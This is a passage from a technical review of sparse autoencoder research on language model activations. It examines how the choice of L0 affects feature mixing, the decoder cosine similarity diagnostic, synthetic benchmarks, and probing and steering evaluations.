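*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* also describes a way to make the loss favour the clean dictionary again. The method adds two reconstruction losses, one at an L0 of 4 and one at an L0 of 8. With equal weights, the SAE still mixed the most widely correlated feature into other latents. When the loss at the higher L0 had 20 times the weight, the SAE recovered all 20 features.

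In the two-feature example, the two losses would correct each other if the features were positively correlated, because the low-L0 loss penalises subtracting f₂ and the high-L0 loss penalises adding it. The 20-feature model has only positive correlations, so it does not test anti-correlated features. For those, the low-L0 loss rewards subtraction and the high-L0 loss does not penalise it, so the combined loss might still leave negative blends.

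### Rare latents in GPT-2

Evidence from a language model also links a larger k to less reliable rare latents, though the study measured reliability rather than mixing. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, using every combination of three widths and three values of k, and tested whether a latent that fires on a text still fires on a paraphrase. For latents active on between 0.5 and 5 per cent of inputs, the average probability of firing on the paraphrase was 0.645 at k = 32, 0.591 at k = 64 and 0.497 at k = 128. Changing the width changed this probability by only about two percentage points. Reconstruction improved as k rose, so here too it favoured the SAEs with less reliable rare latents.

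Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to near-ties at the cutoff, where a small change in wording can swap the last latent selected with the first one rejected. These two latents had almost equal scores on 54 per cent of inputs at k = 128, compared with 10 per cent at k = 32.

Part of the decline may be because a larger k includes weaker activations, which are naturally less stable, so the average could fall even if the dictionary stayed the same. The true L0 of GPT-2's activations is also unknown, so k = 128 is not necessarily too high.

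### Changing L0 during training

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested whether an SAE can recover from a wrong L0 by changing L0 during training on the 50-feature model. They started one SAE at an L0 of 20 and another at 2, moved each L0 linearly to the correct value of 11 over the first 25,000 steps, and kept it there for the last 5,000. The SAE that started too high learned the correct features, but the one that started too low still had many incorrect latents at the end.

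The two-feature example shows why recovery from a high L0 is easy. If l₁ contains −ε of f₂ and L0 falls to the true value of 1, the average error becomes 0.3ε². This error shrinks steadily as ε does, so training can gradually remove the f₂ component from l₁.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the latents learned at a low L0 sit in a local minimum, where every small change increases the loss even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Training with a low L0 rewards the wrong latents and can reorganise the whole dictionary around them, whereas training with a high L0 only fails to penalise them.

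The experiment does not establish that the second SAE was stuck, since it might have been recovering slowly and needed more than 5,000 steps. The second SAE also started proportionally further from the true L0 of 11. Both starting values were 9 away, but 20 is less than twice 11, while 2 is less than a fifth of it. A starting L0 of 6 would have been about as far below 11, in proportion, as 20 is above it.

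### One L0 for thousands of latents

In an SAE trained on language model activations, different latents may need different thresholds, so a single L0 may not suit all of them. Suppose latent A has a value of about 10 when its feature is present but can reach 3 through interference from other features. Latent B has a value of about 2 when its feature is present and at most 0.5 otherwise. A shared threshold would have to be above 3 to stop A from firing on interference and below 2 to let B fire at all, which is impossible. At a threshold of 2.5, A sometimes fires when its feature is absent, and B never fires.

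The toy models hardly test this problem. In the 50-feature model described in the online post *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, every feature has an average strength of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.15. One threshold therefore suits all the latents, so the perfect recovery at the true L0 may make a single setting look better than it would be on real activations.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for signs of the problem in BatchTopK SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. For each SAE, they plotted a histogram of the training activations' projections onto the decoder directions. A latent that mixes many features should have sizeable positive and negative projections on arbitrary inputs, so mixing should widen the histogram's peak around zero.

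| L0 | Shape of the histogram | Interpretation by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Wide peak around zero | L0 too low, with much mixing |
| 200 | Much narrower peak | L0 near the correct value |
| 750 | Even narrower peak, with a large hump at projections above 10 | Perhaps too high for some latents and too low for others |
| 2,000 | Wide peak around zero | L0 too high, with much mixing |

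Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the histogram at 750 has a narrower peak because some latents became cleaner, and a hump because others mixed more features. The histogram pools all the latents, so it cannot confirm this. The hump might partly reflect the larger number of active latents, since a latent that fires usually has a large positive projection. Separate histograms for individual latents would show whether the ones in the hump are more mixed.

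### One threshold or one per latent

A JumpReLU SAE has a separate threshold for each latent, so it could set A's at 5 and B's at 1. In the 50-feature model, a wide range of penalty coefficients gave JumpReLU SAEs an L0 close to 11. On Gemma-2-2b, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs behaved similarly at low L0, but JumpReLU SAEs lost much less of their sparse probing performance at high L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the separate thresholds are part of the reason.

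The threshold measurements offer some support. As L0 rose, JumpReLU thresholds became more varied, as expected if each latent learns its own cutoff. The average JumpReLU threshold also rose, which is surprising because a higher threshold by itself makes firing harder. The encoder biases rose too, and the higher thresholds may have compensated for them. The single BatchTopK threshold was much higher and fell as L0 rose, as expected.

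BatchTopK SAEs can partly adjust individual latents, because each latent's encoder bias can compensate for the common threshold. These biases varied much more in BatchTopK SAEs than in JumpReLU SAEs. But the bias also adds to the latent's value. If B needs a bias of 1 to pass a threshold of 2.5, its value becomes 3 when its feature has a strength of 2, and the reconstruction contains too much of the feature. Changing a JumpReLU threshold affects only whether the latent fires.

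The sparsity penalty could be just as important as the thresholds. In the two-feature example, the clean and mixed dictionaries both reconstruct perfectly at a high L0, but the mixed one uses 0.3 more latents per input. A BatchTopK SAE can use its spare latents without increasing its loss. If each active latent added λ to the loss, as in a simplified JumpReLU SAE, the clean dictionary would have the lower loss for any positive λ.

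This would also explain why L0 stays near the true value in the toy model. Each extra latent adds λ to the loss without reducing the error, while leaving out a feature of strength 1 removes λ but adds an error of about 1. Over a wide range of λ, the loss is therefore lowest when the SAE uses exactly as many latents as there are active features. The effect should be weaker in a language model, which probably has many weak features and no sharp division between active and inactive ones.

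The comparison on Gemma-2-2b cannot distinguish between the two explanations because the SAEs differed in their thresholds, penalties and learning rates. Training a BatchTopK SAE with an added sparsity penalty would test the penalty without introducing separate thresholds.

### Adding a penalty to a TopK SAE

In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) ran a similar test on image models, adding one of two penalties to TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents. Both penalties act on the latent values before the SAE selects the k largest. One penalises the values that are not selected, pushing them towards zero. The other penalises the ratio of the values' L1 norm to their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). This ratio is lowest when a few latents carry most of the total. It does not change if all the values shrink together, so it avoids the shrinkage that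 an L1 penalty usually causes.

They measured how similar the images that activate each latent are to one another. For SAEs trained on a supervised image classifier's embeddings of ImageNet photographs, the scores were:

| k | No penalty | Penalty on unselected values | Ratio penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.414 |
| 64 | 0.239 | 0.309 | 0.289 |
| 128 | 0.155 | 0.193 | 0.164 |

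Reconstruction was as good as it was without a penalty, or slightly better. The gains were smaller for the other two image models, and the ratio penalty slightly lowered the average score in two cases. Both penalties apply only to latents that the SAE selects at least once in the batch. Without this restriction, many more latents died because nothing counteracted the pressure towards zero.

These results show that a sparsity penalty can still help when the number of active latents is limited, but not that it corrects a high L0 in the way the two-feature example suggests. The penalty on unselected values gave the larger gains, yet it would do nothing in that example, where both latents are already selected. It must help in some other way, perhaps by making latents more selective near the cutoff.

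The penalties also made the SAEs less sensitive to changes in k after training. When Jacquier and colleagues kept more latents than in training, the ordinary SAE's reconstruction error rose, but the penalised SAEs' error barely changed. When they kept fewer, only the ratio penalty helped. This robustness applies to reconstruction with an already trained dictionary, so it would not repair directions that an incorrect k had distorted during training.

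### Too many latents on some tokens and too few on others

Even with the right average L0, an SAE can divide its active latents badly among inputs. BatchTopK ranks latents by value, and value depends on the length of the activation as well as its direction. Doubling an activation's length roughly doubles every latent's value on it, apart from the effect of the biases. BatchTopK can therefore keep a latent on a long activation and drop it on a shorter one that matches its direction better.

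Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, argue that this is wasteful because most modern language models rescale an activation before each layer uses it, which removes most of the information about its length. They replaced the usual encoder score with

s = eᵇ‖a‖ᵖ cos(a, w) + b_enc

where a is the centred activation, w is the latent's encoder direction, and b and p are learned. At p = 1 this is the ordinary score up to a constant factor, and at p = 0 the length of the activation has no effect. Training never chose anything close to the ordinary score. With a separate p for each latent, the average was about 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

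They compared the new and old scores using BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents and k = 80 on the language model Qwen3-8B. Both SAEs explained about 77 per cent of the variance, but the best single latent detected labelled concepts with an accuracy of 0.813 under the new score and 0.667 under the old one. Most of the old-score SAE's latents (55,789) had no counterpart in the new-score SAE. These latents fired 86 per cent of the time on the quarter of tokens with the longest activation vectors.

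Changing k would not have solved this. The new score kept an advantage of 8 to 11 percentage points when Naihin and Stambler tried k = 10 and k = 160. Competition between tokens is only part of the cause, because the new score also helped by 5 to 7 points in TopK SAEs, where tokens do not compete. Naihin and Stambler did not test JumpReLU SAEs.

The advantage also depends on the model and the task. It was only 3.4 points on Gemma-2-2b, and it disappeared in the deep layers of models with a different kind of rescaling. The ordinary score was better at detecting sentiment. Some latents tied to long activations may represent information that the probing tasks do not cover. A language model judged about 20 per cent of latents interpretable under either score.

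*SoftSAE* (2026) learns how many latents to activate on each input. Its loss penalises the SAE only when the average number of active latents exceeds a budget, which the designer still has to choose.

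## Detecting a wrong L0 from the decoder

Reconstruction error cannot show that L0 is too low, because feature mixing lowers that error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead propose decoder pairwise cosine similarity (c_dec), the average similarity between decoder directions, as a rough guide for finding the right L0. When L0 is wrong, many latents may take in part of the same feature, which makes their decoder directions more alike. Therefore, c_dec should be lowest near the right L0.

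### How a shared feature raises the average

For an SAE with L latents and decoder directions d₁ to d_L, the formula is

c_dec = [2 / (L(L − 1))] Σ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|

where the sum covers every pair of latents once. The absolute value stops positive and negative cosines from cancelling. The calculation takes a few lines of code, which scale each decoder direction to length 1, multiply the decoder matrix by its own transpose to get all the cosines, and average the absolute values above the diagonal. A dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, but the calculation needs no activations and no labelled texts.

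Suppose the features f₁, f₂ and g are at right angles. Clean latents for f₁ and f₂ have a cosine of 0. Now let each of them contain 0.3 of g:

d₁ = 0.954f₁ + 0.3g

d₂ = 0.954f₂ + 0.3g

The factor 0.954 keeps the length at 1. The f₁ and f₂ parts add nothing to the dot product, but the g parts add 0.3 × 0.3, so the cosine is 0.09. If one latent contained −0.3 of g instead, the cosine would be −0.09 and c_dec would be the same.

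Features in a language model overlap a little anyway, so this cosine of 0.09 has to be clearly larger than the usual overlap. The average absolute cosine between random directions in D dimensions is about √(2/(πD)), which is 0.017 for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2b, less than a fifth of 0.09.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's Theorem G.1 covers the general case without background overlap. If latent i contains an amount γᵢ of g, the cosine between latents i and j is γᵢγⱼ, and c_dec is the average of |γᵢγⱼ| over all pairs. That average is zero for a clean dictionary and positive as soon as two latents contain g. In a remark on real models, they add that the shared component typically dominates the random overlap. This depends on how large and how widespread the component is, as the following estimates for 2,304 dimensions show:

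| Latents that contain g | Amount of g in each | c_dec |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.0166 |
| All | 0.3 | 0.0900 |
| All | 0.1 | 0.0185 |
| One in ten | 0.3 | 0.0173 |

A component of 0.1 in every latent raises c_dec by only about a tenth, because the cosine depends on the square of the component. If one latent in ten contains g, only one pair in a hundred shares it. So c_dec mainly detects features that are mixed into a large part of the dictionary. A low L0 can cause such widespread mixing, as in the 20-feature toy model of *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, where it spread one frequent feature into all the other latents.

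In the theorem, g has no latent of its own, so strictly the theorem describes a dictionary that is one latent too narrow. If g does have a latent, as the widely correlated feature did in the five-feature experiment, the similarity between latents is greater. With five latents, one for g itself and four that each contain 0.3 of g, four pairs have a cosine of 0.3 and six have a cosine of 0.09, so c_dec is 0.17. A designer therefore cannot tell from a high c_dec whether the cause is hedging or a wrong L0. Comparing SAEs of the same width at different L0s partly solves this, because they all lack latents for roughly the same features.

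The first version of *Sparse but Wrong*, from August 2025, mainly used a different measure, the Nth decoder projection. Computing it involves projecting a batch of activations onto all the decoder directions, ranking the projections, and taking one value from well down the list.

### The minimum in toy models

In the toy model with 50 features at right angles, c_dec is lowest at the true L0 of 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then made the test harder by putting the same 50 features into 40 dimensions, which forces them to overlap. Random directions in 40 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.13, almost eight times the background in Gemma-2-2b. With five seeds at each L0, c_dec was still lowest near the true L0.

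For the SAEs with 25 latents, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of about 7.6, the right L0 for that width, rather than at 11. This is the value a designer needs when the number of features is unknown. But c_dec cannot show that the latents at the minimum are clean, because these still showed hedging.

### Sweeps on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on language models at a range of L0s. On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b, they trained three BatchTopK SAEs with different seeds at each L0, using 500 million tokens per SAE. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, they compared BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, training each on a billion tokens. They also trained BatchTopK SAEs on layer 20.

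"Sparse but Wrong" compares c_dec with sparse probing on more than 100 tasks. In the layer 20 sweep, for example, each classifier could use 16 latents. The two measures have little in common, since c_dec uses only the decoder, while the probes use labelled texts and the encoder's outputs.

The curve of c_dec bends near an L0 of 200, which is about where probing scores are best. Above that L0, the curve is so flat that the exact position of its minimum is not very informative. For JumpReLU SAEs, the minimum is nearer to an L0 of 250–300.

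This agreement is fairly good evidence that an L0 far below 200 harms SAEs of this width on these layers, but weaker evidence that shared features cause the harm. Sparse probing scores could also rise with L0 because the probe has more active latents to choose from, and fall again when too many latents fire on the wrong texts. In that case, the two curves would bend for different reasons. Sparse probing is also an imperfect measure of SAE quality.

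Varying the width would be a stronger test. In the toy model, halving the number of latents lowered the L0 at which c_dec is smallest from 11 to 7.6. If c_dec works for the same reason in language models, the bend in c_dec and the peak in probing performance should both occur at a lower L0 in a narrower SAE. The language-model sweeps all use a single width, so they do not test this.

The difference between 200 and 300 also matters. If 300 were right for layer 12, an L0 of 200 would be a third too low, and in the five-feature model an L0 only 15 per cent below the true value deformed the latents badly. Language models may be less sensitive to this error, because many of their features are probably weak and leaving one out has little effect. But the sweeps locate the right L0 only within a broad range, and they do not measure how much harm an error within that range does.

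A designer who wants to use c_dec also has to train SAEs at several L0s and compare them. The value for a single SAE means little, because nobody knows how much the model's true features overlap. If features for related concepts, such as different animals, have similar directions, even a perfect dictionary will have a c_dec above the random background. Comparing eight L0s with three seeds each would take 24 training runs and 12 billion tokens at the scale of the layer 5 sweep. A different width, layer or model would need a new sweep. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to avoid these sweeps by using c_dec to adjust L0 during training, which worked well in toy models but needed a lot of manual tuning in language models.

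### Public SAEs with an L0 below 100

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared their estimate of the right L0 with the L0s of SAEs that researchers share. They included every SAE with an L0 listed in SAELens, a software library for training and loading SAEs, that is also on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents. Most had an L0 below 100, whereas the estimate for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b is 200–250. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

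If the estimate is right, an L0 of 100 is only half the correct value of 200. In the toy model, every latent was a mixture when the L0 was 5 instead of the correct 11, which is a similar error in proportion. An L0 of 200 is still sparse in the ordinary sense, since only 0.6 per cent of the 32,768 latents are active on an average token.

The criticism also applies to earlier work by the same researchers. When Chanin and colleagues balanced hedging against absorption in matryoshka SAEs, they used k = 40 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b with 32,768 latents, the same layer and width as in the later sweep. The low L0 probably mixed the latents in all those SAEs. Comparisons between the SAEs are still fair because they all had the same k, but the best weight for the inner levels might differ at an L0 of 200. Naihin and Stambler still used a low value in 2026, when they trained their main SAEs for Qwen3-8B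 with k = 80.

It is less certain that most public SAEs have this fault. The sweeps cover three layers of one model and one layer of another, and the models have only about one and two billion parameters. The public SAEs come from various models, layers and widths, and the right L0 should be lower for an SAE with fewer than 32,768 latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso see no reason to expect c_dec to behave differently at other layers, but they lacked the resources to sweep every layer. Even if it behaves the same way, the right L0 could still differ. Their estimate is a good reason to distrust an SAE for the middle of Gemma-2-2b with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 40, but for a much larger model it is only a reason to run a sweep.

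The count is also hard to interpret because it gives each SAE equal weight, so a release with one SAE for every layer of a model adds many entries from one design decision. Counting releases, or the SAEs that researchers use in their studies, would better support a claim about common practice.

### Mixed latents with a low c_dec

Theorem G.1 shows that sharing a feature raises c_dec. It does not show that a low c_dec means clean latents. Suppose each latent takes in a different outside feature:

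d₁ = 0.954f₁ + 0.3g₁

d₂ = 0.954f₂ + 0.3g₂

If all four features are at right angles to each other, the cosine between the latents is 0. Each latent is as badly mixed as before, but c_dec is the same as for a clean dictionary.

This could easily happen in language models. In a narrow dictionary, a latent for dogs might take in part of "poodle", and a latent for cars part of "taxi". Because "poodle" and "taxi" have different parent features, this hedging adds almost nothing to c_dec. A frequent feature correlated with thousands of others is much easier to detect, because it enters thousands of latents.

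Latents that mix each other's features can still be at right angles. For example, 0.8f₁ + 0.6f₂ and 0.8f₂ − 0.6f₁ have a cosine of 0, although neither is close to a single feature. The latents in any rotation of a clean dictionary are also at right angles, so c_dec can be zero with any amount of mixing.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, even random directions have a low c_dec. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares ordinary SAEs with versions whose decoders are frozen at their random initial directions. For TopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, the frozen versions remained competitive on standard quality measures. Their decoders should have a c_dec of about 0.017, as low as one would expect from clean features that overlap at random. The paper also reports that the decoder directions of a JumpReLU SAE had barely moved after 10 per cent of training. If they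 stay close to their initial directions, a low c_dec may partly reflect the random initialization.

This may explain why the curve is so flat above the right L0, and why Chanin and Garriga-Alonso find that c_dec agrees less well with sparse probing there. In the 20-feature model, an L0 that was too high also damaged the latents, but no single feature spread through the dictionary. Suppose each latent also contains 0.3 of one other latent's feature. With 50 latents and orthogonal features, about 4 per cent of the pairs are affected, and c_dec rises from 0 to 0.012. With 32,768 latents, the affected share is 0.006 per cent, and c_dec rises by less than 0.00002. A bend in the curve can therefore show where L0 becomes too low, but a higher L0 may still do harm even where the curve is flat.

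The flat part may also occur because a higher L0 cleans up some latents while damaging others. Researchers could test this by calculating each latent's average cosine similarity with all the others and checking whether these averages reach their minima at different L0s.

c_dec is computed without the encoder, so it also misses latents that have the right direction but fire on the wrong inputs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that, in toy models, an SAE can learn a decoder direction that matches a feature while the latent almost never fires for that feature, because other latents take the k places. Chanin found that, in synthetic data, raising L0 from 15 to 45 made feature detection worse in four of five SAE designs, even though the match between decoder directions and true features held steady or improved slightly.

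### Other causes of a high c_dec

Feature absorption also makes decoder directions more alike. Under full absorption, the child latent's decoder direction is an equal mix of the parent and child features, so its cosine similarity with the parent latent's direction is 0.71. The latents of two children of the same parent have a cosine similarity of 0.5. A very general parent with thousands of children could raise c_dec noticeably. If the amount of absorption changes with L0, part of the c_dec curve reflects absorption rather than correlated features blending together.

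Decoder directions may also concentrate in the part of the space where activations vary most, which could inflate c_dec just as it could inflate hedging degree. If they were all random directions within the same 400-dimensional subspace, c_dec would be about 0.04, more than twice the usual background. A low L0 might cause this concentration, because each active latent then has to account for more of an activation.

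Dead latents have the opposite effect. The published code averages over all latents, including those that never fire. If half the latents were dead and had kept random directions, only a quarter of the pairs would consist of two live latents. A feature shared by all the live latents would then raise c_dec by only about a quarter as much as it would if the average covered live latents alone. The auxiliary loss should keep most latents alive, but the number of dead latents may still vary with L0.

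Some features have a more complicated shape than a single direction, and an SAE may cover such a shape with many similar latents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) looked for such latents by comparing each latent's decoder direction with its nearest neighbour. The neighbours were much closer than random directions, but few latents had an almost identical one. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. In the one SAE where the paper examined these latents, all the neighbours were dead. Almost identical latents were more common in SAEs for the image model Inception-v1.

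Near-duplicates hardly affect c_dec, however. If a dictionary of 32,768 latents consisted of 16,384 identical pairs, half the dictionary would be redundant, but only those 16,384 of the 537 million possible pairs would have a cosine of 1. This would raise c_dec by about 0.00003. Latents that cover a curved feature would affect c_dec noticeably only if a large share of the dictionary covered the same feature.

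Different summaries of the same cosines can therefore rank SAEs differently. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the similarity of latents in SAEs for the small language model Pythia-70m. A TopK SAE looked better than the paper's own design by the 90th percentile, which was lower (0.327 against 0.516). But the TopK SAE's most similar latents were nearly identical, and more alike than those in the paper's design. Almost 14 per cent of the TopK SAE's latents were also dead, compared with about 1 per cent in the paper's design.

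Similar decoder directions can also mean that two latents represent the same concept. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) uses decoder cosine similarity to find such redundant latents. It argues that encoder directions are less suitable because they depend mainly on the need for sparsity, so two latents can have similar encoders without sharing any meaning. This supports using the decoder for c_dec, but two latents with a cosine of 0.5 might both contain a third feature, or they might be two versions of one feature.

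No one other than Chanin and Garriga-Alonso appears to have published a test of c_dec itself by October 2026. A researcher could run one with SynthSAEBench by training SAEs on its synthetic data at many L0s and checking whether c_dec is lowest where the latents best match the true features, and whether the minimum stays there when only the overlaps or only the hierarchies change.

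## Tests of width and L0 on synthetic data and on downstream tasks

The toy models of hedging and mixing have at most 50 features, and the case for an L0 near 200 in Gemma-2-2b rests partly on sparse probing. SynthSAEBench can help check both, because it is far larger than the toy models and the experimenter still knows every feature. But it is not an independent test, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released it after writing *Sparse but Wrong*, and Chanin also wrote the study that uses it to check probing scores.

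### How SynthSAEBench generates activations

The program builds each activation in five steps:

1. Draw a number gᵢ for every feature i from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The numbers are correlated because they share 25 random factors, each of which moves many of them at once.
2. Turn feature i on if gᵢ exceeds Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the feature's activation probability and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a point on the normal curve. A feature with a probability of 0.05, for example, turns on when gᵢ is above 1.645.
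3. Turn off every child whose parent is off. If several children of one parent are on, keep one at random.
4. Give each remaining feature a strength from a normal distribution, with negative values set to zero. The average strength falls from 5 for the most frequent feature to 4 for the rarest, and a child's strength also grows with its parent's.
5. Multiply each feature's direction by its strength, sum the results and add a constant bias.

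The standard version has 16,384 features with random directions in 768 dimensions. The cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour averages 0.15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate is about the same as for a billion features in Gemma-2-2b. The hierarchies contain 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, each with four children per parent and three levels below the root. Activation probabilities range from 0.05 to 40 per cent, and the true L0 is 34.

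With the recommended 4,096 latents, every SAE is expected to hedge. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width because they want designs that recover features cleanly even in a narrow dictionary.

### Precision, recall and the best L0

They trained L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs at L0s from 15 to 45, with five seeds per L0, and scored the decoder and encoder separately.

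The decoder score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which despite its name is an average cosine similarity. It pairs each latent with a different true feature to maximize the total cosine similarity, then averages over the pairs.

The encoder score, F1, measures how well each latent detects the feature closest to its decoder direction. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires, and F1 is their harmonic mean. For example, if a feature is present on 1,000 inputs and its latent fires on 900 of them and on 300 others, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.90 and F1 is 0.82. If a higher L0 makes the latent fire on 950 inputs with the feature and 600 without it, recall rises to 0.95, but precision falls to 0.61 and F1 to 0.75.

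The trained SAEs showed the same trade-off, with higher recall and lower precision as L0 rose. No design detected features very well at any L0, and the best, the matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression classifiers that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained with labels, directly on the activations, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contain the information needed to detect those features. The online post *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* gives the best MCC as 0.78. A unit-length latent with that cosine similarity to its feature has a component of length 0.63 in other directions, though the average may include latents that never learned a feature.

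Neither MCC nor F1 peaks clearly at the true L0 of 34. MCC has no clear peak at all. F1 falls as L0 rises from 15 in four of the five designs that Chanin measured, and peaks at about 25 to 30 in the fifth, the matryoshka SAE.

An SAE with 4,096 latents, however, should not need an L0 of 34, because it covers only a quarter of the features. If activation probabilities fell with the inverse square root of a feature's rank, the most frequent quarter would account for half of all activations, giving an L0 of 17. The benchmark's rarest features are rarer than this, so the right L0 is probably a little above 20. The matryoshka SAEs peak somewhat above that estimate and the other designs peak below it, so the agreement is rough at best.

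The results also fit the toy models poorly. Most designs detected features best at an L0 of 15, which should be low enough to cause mixing. An L0 of 45, about twice the estimate, did not lower the average match between latents and features, whereas in the 50-feature toy model an L0 of 18 instead of 11 was enough to mix some latents. That toy SAE had a latent for every feature, and the feature directions did not overlap. In SynthSAEBench, hedging and overlap may do so much damage that any further mixing from a wrong L0 is hard to see.

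The two scores also support different choices of L0. On this evidence, a researcher who uses single latents as detectors would choose a low L0, but one who uses only the decoder directions, to steer a model, would have no reason to.

### Better reconstruction from chance overlaps

To find out why Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct SynthSAEBench activations so well even though their latents are poor, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 and kept L0 at 25. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more and are harder to separate. As overlap grew, the Matching Pursuit SAE explained more of the variance even though its MCC and F1 fell, while the other designs explained less.

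This follows from choosing latents one at a time, each to match the remainder left by the earlier ones. Even if the remainder were a random vector, the best match among the 4,096 directions would by chance have a cosine of about 0.24 in 256 dimensions and 0.10 in 1,536. A single pick unrelated to the features present would therefore remove about 6 per cent of the remaining squared error in the first case and 1 per cent in the second. An ordinary encoder can't benefit from these chance matches as easily, because it compares every latent with the original activation, not the remainder.

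This is a second way for an SAE to reconstruct well with the wrong latents, and it can happen even when features are uncorrelated. An SAE designer who sees better reconstruction at the same L0 therefore has to rule out at least two ways the latents could be wrong.

### Checking probing scores against known features

Designers usually compare SAEs for language models with the *SAEBench* suite (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025). Chanin built synthetic versions of three of its measures and compared the scores these gave with the true quality of 35 SAEs, covering each of the five designs at seven L0s.

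The table shows rank correlations between the sparse probing score and the true score. A value of 1 means the two scores rank the SAEs in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The combinations are concepts such as "feature A or feature B", which are tested because a human-labeled concept may correspond to several features.

| Concept to detect | Latents used, k | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
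|---|---|---|---|
| Single feature | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Single feature | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Combination of features | 1 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Combination of features | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |

Sparse probing did much better than TPP and SCR. With its usual setting, TPP had a correlation of about zero with MCC, and SCR gave a perfect SAE a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Both scores also fell during training at some settings, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

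The correlation with F1 is weaker because a probing classifier can set its own threshold for each latent, so firing too often makes a latent only slightly less useful to the classifier. Probing can therefore still favour a high L0 after the latents have become worse detectors on their own.

Probing also doesn't use the decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a public SAE for Gemma-2-2b, so that every latent would write the wrong direction into the model. Accuracy on a probing test with 113 datasets stayed at 0.881. An SAE with random weights and the same L0 scored 0.745, so the range between useless and good SAEs is fairly narrow. On single synthetic features with k = 16, almost every SAE scored above 0.99, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

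Finding the best L0 is harder than ranking assorted SAEs. In one variation, Chanin halved the features' activation probabilities and trained five SAEs at different L0s. This time, MCC did not simply rise or fall with L0, and its rank correlation with single-feature probing was zero. Chanin attributes the zero to the shape of the MCC curve, not to a fault in probing. But choosing the L0 where the probing score peaks relies on that score tracking MCC even when MCC changes direction. Five SAEs and a single seed are too few to show that it can't, and nobody seems to have tested this properly.

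This weakens the evidence from the language-model sweeps but doesn't eliminate it. Sparse probing is still the best available measure, and since c_dec and probing test different halves of the SAE, a fault in one half is unlikely to explain why both indicate an L0 near 200. The probing peak can't show that the decoder directions are clean at that L0, or that each latent fires on the right inputs without a classifier to correct its threshold.

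### Probing for real concepts

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They used public JumpReLU SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they trained a probe on the k latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. The main baseline was a logistic regression on the whole activation.

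Kantamneni and colleagues first compared all the available widths and L0s. Larger L0s gave better classifiers, while width hardly mattered, so they used the largest L0 at each of three widths, from about 16,000 latents to about a million.

The result for L0 agrees with the claim that many public SAEs have too low an L0, but we would also expect it if a higher L0 only gave the classifier more active latents to choose from. The result for width fits the hedging account less well. A dictionary with a million latents leaves out far fewer features than one with 16,000, so its latents should hedge less and detect concepts better. Worse absorption in the wider dictionary could have cancelled this gain, but Kantamneni and colleagues did not measure hedging or absorption.

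Even with the largest L0s, the SAEs did not improve results overall. For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the best validation score. When they added SAE classifiers to the candidates, an SAE classifier was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly. SAEs also gave no overall improvement when training sets were small or classes were unbalanced, and SAE classifiers did worse than logistic regression when some of the training labels were wrong.

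The SAE classifiers beat the last-token baselines on 2.2 per cent of tasks when they used latents from only the last token, and on 19.6 per cent when they used latents from every token. The second figure fell to 8.7 per cent when the baselines could also use every token, so the apparent gain was partly due to limiting the baselines to the last token.

### Steering at different L0s

*AxBench* (2025) compares ways of making a language model include a given concept in its answers. According to *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), another language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero. SAEs did worse than simple baselines, and prompting the model did best.

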